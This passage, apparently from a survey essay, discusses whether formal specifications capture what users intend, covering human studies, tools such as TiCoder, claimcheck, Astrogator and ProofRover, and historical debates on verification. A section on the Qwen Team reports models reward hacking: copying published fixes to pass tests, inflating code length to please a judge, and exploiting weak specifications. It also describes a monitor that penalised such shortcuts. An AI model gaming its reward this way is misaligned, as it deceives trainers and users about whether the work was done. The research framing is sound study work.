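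One specification is not always stronger than the other. The two readings of "remove duplicates" require different results for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], so neither implies the other. The oracle could find this list and report both results, but only the programmer knows which one they expected.

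## Can people tell whether a specification says what they meant?

A programmer who wants the largest element of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] will reject 2,147,483,647 at once. It is harder to notice that a postcondition allows that answer, and experiments suggest that even people trained in logic often miss this kind of flaw.

### Reading formulas

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which describes how things change over time. G[0,20] in front of a condition means the condition holds throughout the time from 0 to 20, and F[0,20] means it holds at least once in that time.

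Each participant saw 30 pairs of a starting position and a specification, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for the blue team. They could answer "yes", "no, because some permitted plan loses", or "no, because no plan can meet the specification". For example, a specification that only requires blue to avoid the red robots and reach the flag is too weak, because it also allows plans that never carry the flag home.

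Participants got an average of 13.6 answers right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered yes would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer yes, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A reader with that habit would approve the first largest-element specification, because a correct search meets it.

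Participants who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28), but the 13 who knew the most were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people understand linear temporal logic, whose operators include "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". They used a first round with 90 students to find promising questions, then tested three more groups on translating formulas into English and English into formulas.

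| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

When writing formulas, people most often made the mistake of leaving out an "always", so that a rule meant for all times applied only at the start. When reading them, many forgot that "x until y" requires y to happen eventually. Another formula required that whenever a red light is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the one after. Eight answers described a light that blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues suggest that people might have noticed this if they had also been asked for one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

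These results apply only partly to program specifications. A Dafny postcondition usually relates the input and output of a single call, so readers have no "next" or "until" to confuse. Siu and colleagues' participants also had to work out robot movements, and most had no training in formal methods. But the mistake about the blinking light is the same kind as accepting the one-way implication for sorted and rotated arrays.

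Experiments with Z, a notation for describing how operations change a program's state, come closer to testing how well people understand program specifications. Siu and colleagues summarize a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer in which students on a specification course interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. CLEVER provides more direct evidence, since half of its reference specifications were wrong even though a second person had reviewed each one.

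### Asking about examples

TiCoder, a system by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, asks people about examples of behaviour instead. A model writes several programs for a request, along with some tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. If n⁺ programs pass a test and n⁻ fail it, the test's score is

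min(n⁺, n⁻) / max(n⁺, n⁻).

A test scores 2/3 if two of five programs pass it, and 0 if all five pass, because then no answer could eliminate any of them. The user replies that the example is right, wrong or undefined, where "undefined" means that the program should never receive that input. TiCoder then discards the programs that disagree with a reply of "right" or "wrong", and keeps them all if the reply is "undefined". In another version, the user supplies the correct output.

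Fifteen programmers tried three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task had five candidate programs, one of them correct. The control assistant showed all five. With the other two assistants, programmers first answered questions about two examples.

| | No questions | Approve or reject examples | Supply outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final judgement | 40% | 84% | 64% |
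| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, as were both reductions in mental load. The other differences in accuracy and time could be due to chance in such a small study.

Recognizing a right answer was easier than producing one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone approved when the assistant proposed 0 for [1, 2, 4, 6], but half of the participants said 3 when it asked them for the answer. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the assistant had proposed it, although participants did reject the wrong outputs proposed in another task.

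The experimenters wrote and explained the requests, so the study tested whether people could apply a given description to examples, not whether they knew what they wanted. It also used examples to choose programs rather than specifications. Approved examples can still expose a faulty specification, as in the automatic scoring described earlier.

Whether a user's answer exposes a wrong specification depends on the example. Suppose a user confirms that the result for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] should be 5. Both largest-element specifications accept 5, and so does one that wrongly requires the last element. Asking whether 6 would also be acceptable distinguishes the weak specification from the repaired one, and asking about [5, 1] distinguishes "largest" from "last". But a tool can find these questions only if its candidates include the alternatives. If every candidate program returns the last element,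 TiCoder has no basis for asking about [5, 1].

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies a similar idea to temporal formulas, combining labelled examples with questions in plain language. A study with human users has not yet been done.

### Translating the specification back

Another approach is to translate the specification into English and compare the result with the request. In February 2026, Midspiral announced claimcheck, a tool that does this. In *New open tool*, fernanda explains that it is meant to narrow the gap between what a proof guarantees and what its author intended.

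According to Socket's *claimcheck* page, a person or coding agent first pairs each requirement with a Dafny lemma, a separately proved statement about the program. One model then translates the lemmas into English without seeing the requirements, which is meant to stop it from reading the requirements into the lemmas. A second model compares each translation with its requirement and marks the pair "confirmed" or "disputed".

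Here is how this could expose the missing line in the first largest-element specification:

1. The request is "return the largest element of a non-empty array".
2. The translator sees only the precondition and postcondition, and writes "for a non-empty array, return a number at least as large as every element".
3. The comparison finds that the request calls for an element of the array, while the translation allows any sufficiently large number. The result is "disputed".

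The method fails if the translator adds the missing condition. A related tool, described on Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck* page, compares a function's specification with a contract in plain English. The page lists a function called clamp as its example of a faithful contract. To clamp a number x to the range from lo to hi is to leave it unchanged if it is inside the range and otherwise replace it with the nearer limit. The printed specification, in Dafny's notation, is:

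```
method Clamp(x: int, lo: int, hi: int) returns (r: int)
  requires lo <= hi
  ensures lo <= r <= hi
```

The specification doesn't connect the result to x, so a program that always returns lo meets it, although clamping 5 to the range from 0 to 10 should give 5. A literal translation, "if lo is at most hi, return a number from lo to hi", would show the omission. But a translator that recognizes the function's name might write "limit x to the range from lo to hi". That matches the English contract, which says that the function clamps x and that the result never leaves the range, so someone comparing the two could accept a specification that is too weak. Replacing the name with a neutral one before translation would remove that clue, though a model might still guess the purpose from the formula.

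The Claimcheck evaluation used 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas. Eight of the lemmas were deliberately made wrong by weakening a postcondition, narrowing the scope or stating something trivially true. The table shows the results of three versions.

| Version | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Separate models translate and compare | 104 of 108, over three runs (96.3%) |
| One model, instructed to translate before comparing | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |
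| Claude Code, with everything visible at once | 25 of 36 (69.4%) |

Confirming every pair would have scored 77.8%, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how many faults a version catches. The published figures do not separate missed faults from false alarms, so the best version, which made four errors, could have caught anywhere from 20 (83%) to all 24 of the faults. The makers credit the better results to separating translation from comparison. That is plausible, but the versions also differed in their prompts and in how many pairs they handled at once, and two of them were run only once.

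Nobody has shown that these translations help people judge specifications. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people did no better with English text than with formulas. A user may therefore also need to see the comparison with the request, or an example of an unwanted result that the specification allows.

### A restricted language close to English

Users of Astrogator can read the specification because it is written in a restricted language designed to look like English. Councilman, Fu and colleagues built Astrogator for Ansible, a language for configuring computers over a network, and describe it in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025). They argue that only the user can confirm the specification, since nobody else has direct access to what the user wants.

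Suppose a user asks to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b". The file could stay on the remote computer, move to it from the controlling computer, or move in the opposite direction. Councilman and colleagues meant the first, but all six models they asked wrote code that copied from the controller. In Astrogator's language, the request becomes something like:

```
copy file from remote "/path/a" to remote "/path/b"
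```

The user can see which computer each path refers to without knowing any Ansible. The language also hides details that a user may not know. For example, the user can write "install numpy", and a hand-built knowledge base supplies the correct package name for each operating system.

A specification may still leave choices open, such as who should own a new file. After a model writes a program, Astrogator identifies the program's additional assumptions so that the user can accept or reject them. This avoids asking the user about every possible detail in advance.

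To test the verifier Astrogator, Councilman and colleagues wrote specifications for 21 tasks by hand and had six models produce 1,260 programs. Astrogator accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). Of the 70 incorrect programs it accepted, 61 would have worked under additional assumptions. It accepted 49 incorrect programs in the file-copying task, mainly because copying from the controller gives the right result if the file there has the same contents as the intended source. Astrogator reports such assumptions, but the test did not include users who could read them.

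When a formal language looks like English, readers can also infer requirements that it doesn't express. For "if the file does not exist, create it", Astrogator accepted programs that overwrote the file when it did exist. Most people would take the sentence to mean that an existing file should stay as it is, but the specification did not require that. A user could easily approve the specification without noticing the difference.

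### Repairing code, specification and tests together

Mirchev, Costea and colleagues (2024), in *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models*, treat disagreements between versions of a request as clues to what the user wants. Their tool, ProofRover, starts with a program and a specification that a model derived from the same request, and can also use tests. It keeps what they agree on and tries to repair the rest, changing as little as possible. It then translates the result back into English for the programmer to inspect.

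In one ProofRover example, a program finds the position of the first odd number in an array, or returns −1 if there is none. The specification, however, requires every result to be the position of an odd number. ProofRover weakens the specification so that this requirement applies only when the result is a valid position. It then uses a trusted test with the array [2, 2, 4] to add a requirement that the result be −1 when every number is even.

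After these repairs, a program that always returns −1 still meets the specification, because no clause rules out −1 when the array contains an odd number. A test requiring a non-negative result for [2, 3, 4] would expose the gap. The repair therefore depends on which tests the user supplies or approves. If a trusted test instead requires the result to be minus the array's length when there is no odd number, ProofRover changes both the program and the specification to match.

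Depending on the model and settings, ProofRover made program and specification agree in 22 to 31 of 60 cases, compared with 11 to 14 when a model only tried to fix the errors the verifier reported. The specifications became only slightly stronger, with the average share of altered outputs they rejected rising from 48% to 51%. In a separate set of cases that also used tests, it rose from 27% to 88%. The altered outputs came from tests, so part of that gain may reflect a close fit to the tested inputs.

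Mirchev and colleagues also gave the English summaries to models, which produced verified programs more often from the summaries than from the original requests. The researchers take this as evidence that the summaries were less ambiguous. However, a clear summary can still describe the wrong task, and no users checked whether the summaries matched what they wanted.

### The cost of asking

The first few questions about examples appear to be the most useful. Fakhoury and colleagues used a correct reference program in place of users to answer TiCoder's questions. On 427 short Python problems, GPT-4-32k's first-choice program was right 67.1% of the time without TiCoder, 81.6% after one answer and 83.7% after five. Some of the gain from the first answer may not depend on the user, because TiCoder also ranks programs by how many of the model's tests they pass. More answers could not have raised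 the result above 87.4%, because only that share of problems had a correct program among the model's 100.

Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so separating 100 different behaviours takes at least seven questions. Users also make mistakes. If each answer independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 90% for two questions and 77% for five. One wrong answer about an example makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so asking more questions can make the final result worse. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting users skip questions.

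A programmer may know exactly what a program should do and still struggle to give its output for a particular input, such as the hundredth prime number. In other cases, they haven't yet decided what the output should be. Someone who wants the largest element of an array may never have thought about empty arrays, and may decide what should happen only when a tool prompts them. "I haven't decided" is different from "this input will never occur", which belongs in the precondition, and from "any result is fine", which belongs in the postcondition. If the tool accepts only those last two answers or a particular output, an undecided programmer has to guess. If that guess goes into the specification, a model can lose its reward for writing the program that the programmer would later have preferred.

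## Can the specification gap be closed?

Computer scientists were already arguing in the 1970s about whether a proof can show that a program does what people want. Later work has answered some of the objections to proof, but the objections about specifications still apply. Two positions from 2026 build on them.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification was bound to fail. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result. Nobody would do this with a 20,000-line proof about a 300-line program, so such a proof could not make anyone more confident in the program.

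This objection is not about specifications, and it is weaker now than when it was made. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far too long for anyone to read, but several independent proof checkers accepted it. The social process still took place, but experts read the short formal statement instead of the proof.

De Millo and colleagues' arguments about specifications have held up better. A requirement starts out informal and a program is formal, so someone has to get from one to the other at some point without a proof. They argued that a proof of agreement has value only if the program and the specification have separate origins. This matters more now that one model can write both and build the same misreading into each. They also pointed out that the specifications of real systems are long, peculiar and constantly changing. The payroll of the French national railway, for example,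 needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

W. D. Maurer believed in verification but accepted the need for an informal step. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a collection of readers' letters, Maurer distinguished whether a program meets its specification from whether the specification matches what users want, and wrote that "we have no way of proving what users want". Maurer expected bugs in verified programs to be like a program sending a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified otherwise.

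Another correspondent, Richard Hill, thought ways to avoid wrong specifications were much more urgent than proofs. Hill cited a survey of 69 organizations that spent an average of 48% of their staff hours maintaining and enhancing existing programs. Enhancements for users took 40% of that time, while emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17%. These figures don't measure specification errors, because users may have wanted something new. Hill also observed that users notice a wrong specification very quickly. In training, no user sees the programs, so a wrong specification can keep producing rewards.

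Joshua Turner objected that a formal specification is really another program, about as long as the original and as likely to contain mistakes. He is wrong about sorting, where the same two conditions specify every algorithm, but closer to right about repairs to real projects. SWE-Proof's specifications are typically many times longer than the fixes, though they also have to describe behaviour that the fixes don't change.

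In a later note on *Letter to the Editor*, a contribution to the same debate, Lamport credited De Millo and colleagues with excellent observations. But he thought they had set up a false choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive supporters.

### The moon and the machine

On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) concluded that a proof of correctness could not have prevented the false alarm. Every program relies on a model that leaves out most of the world. Traffic lights that detect cars by their metal, for instance, often miss bicycles. A proof relates the program to the model, but no theory relates the model to the world.

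Smith also asked whose intent counts. The public may want peace, the president a strong defence, and the technician a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four. Only the technician's intent is easy to write as a formula.

These arguments, like those about the turnstile at the zoo, concern specifications and the assumptions behind them. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whom egdaylight quotes, likewise blames unsafe requirements for virtually all accidents involving software. But Smith treated mathematics as a special case, because its subject matter consists of models. A program that sorts numbers is in much the same position. Its specification can still differ from what somebody wanted, but events in the physical world, such as a moonrise, can't make it wrong.

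Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argued that logic can establish facts about algorithms but can never guarantee how a program will perform, because a running program is a physical process. Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, replied that researchers had never claimed absolute guarantees about hardware, and Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, took the middle position that a proof is about a mathematical model of the computer, but that people usually have good reasons to trust that model, better than they have for most models in applied mathematics.

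Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offered a refutation in a few lines. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that any program meets it, even one running on real hardware. This defeats the literal claim that verification is impossible, but such a specification would be useless as a reward. In any case, Fetzer's argument doesn't bear on the specification gap, because even on a flawless machine, the program that always returns 2,147,483,647 would meet the unrepaired largest-element specification.

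### Choosing how much to specify

Lahiri does not expect to close the gap completely. Autoformalization aims to translate a whole request, whereas Lahiri's "intent formalization" lets people choose how much to specify, depending on how reliable the program has to be. For the largest element, the options might be:

- a test, such as that the result for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] is 5
- a condition that software checks on every run, such as that the result occurs in the array
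- a full specification in a language like Dafny, with a proof for every array
- a description in a specialized language, from which a tool generates the program

A specification can be useful without being complete. Lahiri reports that model-written postconditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J. Lahiri considers checking the specifications the main bottleneck, because only the user knows whether they are right.

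This approach works well for someone checking a program whose author was trying to get it right. A check that no element exceeds the result will catch a search for the maximum that wrongly skips the last element, if that element is the largest. The same condition is much riskier as a reward, because a model can satisfy it by returning a large constant. Lahiri's advice is about reliable software, so it carries over only partly to training.

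Even a specification that generates the whole program can be wrong. In 3DGen, models translate the prose of internet standards into 3D, a language for describing data formats. A tool then generates a parser in C or Rust that provably matches the 3D description. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 network formats, but if the models mistranslate a standard, the parser will provably match the wrong format.

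### Verifiers that need rebuilding

*The Verification Horizon* is more pessimistic. The Qwen Team regards every verifier as a proxy for intent, partly because people often can't say everything they want until they see a counterexample. Someone who receives Maurer's cheque for $0.00 will know at once which condition was missing. Training widens the gap because the model learns to exploit differences between the proxy and intent. The team concludes that no fixed reward will keep working as models improve, so trainers have to keep rebuilding their verifiers.

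In one experiment, the team trained Qwen-Turbo to resolve software issues, using test results as the reward. A model could pass some tests by finding the project's published fix instead of debugging the code. A monitor therefore examined the commands, network access and edits in each attempt, and the team penalized attempts in which the monitor recognized a shortcut. Periodically, a reviewing model looked for new shortcuts in recent attempts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

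| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with a recognized shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed, with no recognized shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A trainer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. The monitor's benefit may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the monitor used in training also counted the shortcuts. An attempt that used a shortcut the monitor didn't recognize would appear in the second row.

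The experiment supports updating a monitor during training, but it is only indirect evidence about wrong specifications, because a fix copied from the project itself probably does what the user wanted. The harm resembles that of the leaked formula in Tan's farm task, where the model earned a reward without practising the skill. The team also based the reward on tests and did not try formal specifications.

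The Qwen Team's work on web pages is more relevant to the specification gap. When a judge model scored pages from their code and screenshots, the model being trained learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. Replacing that judge with one that operated each page in a browser avoided this problem.

The team also used a model to check whether each software task had a clear request and tests that matched it. Tasks that another model never solved were much more likely to fail this check, so a task that seems hard may instead be badly specified.

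### Specifications that can stay fixed

Some fixed rewards can last. The repaired sorting specification, for example, allows exactly one output for each list of whole numbers. A stronger model might exploit a bug in the verifier or write a very slow program, but it cannot find an unwanted output that the specification accepts.

Other programs have short specifications because they must agree with something that already exists. A printer in this sense is a function that turns a value into text, and a parser turns the text back into a value. Their main requirement fits on one line, where `Some(v)` means that parsing succeeded and produced v:

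```
forall v :: Parse(Print(v)) == Some(v)
```

If people trust the printer, this line determines what the parser must do with any text the printer can produce. It does not cover other text. If the printer never writes spaces, for example, the parser could read "[1, 2]" as [7]. The author could require the parser to reject everything the printer would not write, but that is too strict if people also write files by hand.

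An optimized routine can use a simple, slow version as its specification:

```
ensures Fast(a) == Slow(a)
```

Any bug in the slow version then becomes part of the specification. If `Slow` is the search that starts from 0, `Fast` must also return 0 for [−2, −7]. A model could earn the full reward by submitting the slow version unchanged, so the trainer also has to measure speed. Exact equality can be too strict for floating-point numbers, because adding them in a different order can change the rounding.

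When many programs share a specification, people can spend more time reviewing it. Every routine that sorts whole numbers can use the same two conditions. Lahiri notes that a single class invariant, a condition that a data structure must always satisfy, can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

Careful review can also be worthwhile in training, where a model attempts each task many times. CLEVER's specifications took about 40 minutes each to write and review. At that pace, Tan's 618 training tasks would take one person about 412 hours, or roughly ten working weeks. A large laboratory could manage this work, but half of CLEVER's specifications were wrong despite the review, and an error in a training specification would affect every attempt at that task.

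### How much software is like this?

De Millo and colleagues thought very little real software had such specifications. They considered algorithms and production systems different in kind, because an algorithm's specification can stay the same for centuries while a real system's may change daily. They also cited an estimate that user interfaces and error messages make up more than half the code in production systems.

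The estimate is old, but the Qwen Team's web tasks suggest something similar. The team broke 671 tasks into checklists with an average of 25.9 items each. Only 37.7% of the items concerned what the page does, while 35.5% concerned its appearance, layout or ease of use. A formula could express some items in the second group, such as a rule that two buttons must not overlap, but it could not express that a page looks good.

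Software that is hard to specify can fail because of errors in carrying out a request as well as misunderstandings of it. The Qwen Team had a model classify messages from the company's senior engineers to a coding assistant. Of the messages after the opening request, 20% were negative. Errors in carrying out the task made up 56.6% of the reasons for these complaints, and misunderstandings made up 21.1%. Proofs might have prevented some of the errors if there had been specifications. The figures may understate misunderstandings, because engineers can complain only about problems they notice, and a missing requirement may take longer to notice than a crash.

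Many programs have parts that are easy to specify and parts that are hard to specify. No short formula can replace the railway's 3,000 pay rates. But the total paid out should equal the sum of the payslips, and no payment should be zero or negative. These conditions are short and unlikely to change. A program proved to meet them would never send a cheque for $0.00, though it could still use the wrong rate for a driver on an uphill route.

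### Where the positions conflict

Lahiri and the Qwen Team agree that the user is the final authority on what a program should do. They differ partly because they emphasize different software. Lahiri's examples are mostly parsers, data structures and short functions, and Lahiri lists real-world systems as an open problem, asking what a postcondition would mean for some of them. The Qwen Team works on repairs to large projects, on web pages, and on entire codebases written from a description.

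The two positions conflict over tasks that people can specify formally but may specify incompletely. Lahiri's approach is to check the specification first, using tests, altered outputs and questions to the user. The Qwen Team would expect a strong model to find whatever the check missed, so the team would keep inspecting the model's programs and revising the reward. Earlier experiments support each view in some cases. Zhang's weak tests did little measurable harm to a small model, whereas Moya and colleagues' model learned to copy a hint and almost stopped giving correct answers.

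Even a perfect specification becomes outdated if the user's wishes change. For example, a railway that changes its pay rates needs a new specification. Specifications therefore need updating, but this doesn't show that stronger models will get around one that still matches what the user wants.

A direct test would train a model on a fixed set of carefully checked formal specifications and measure how often its verified programs do something users don't want as the model improves. The Qwen Team did not train on formal specifications. Lahiri describes one system, Auto-Verus, that used scores for specification quality to select training data, and its proofs succeeded 3.6 times as often as those of GPT-4o without this training. But that result doesn't measure whether the programs did what users wanted.
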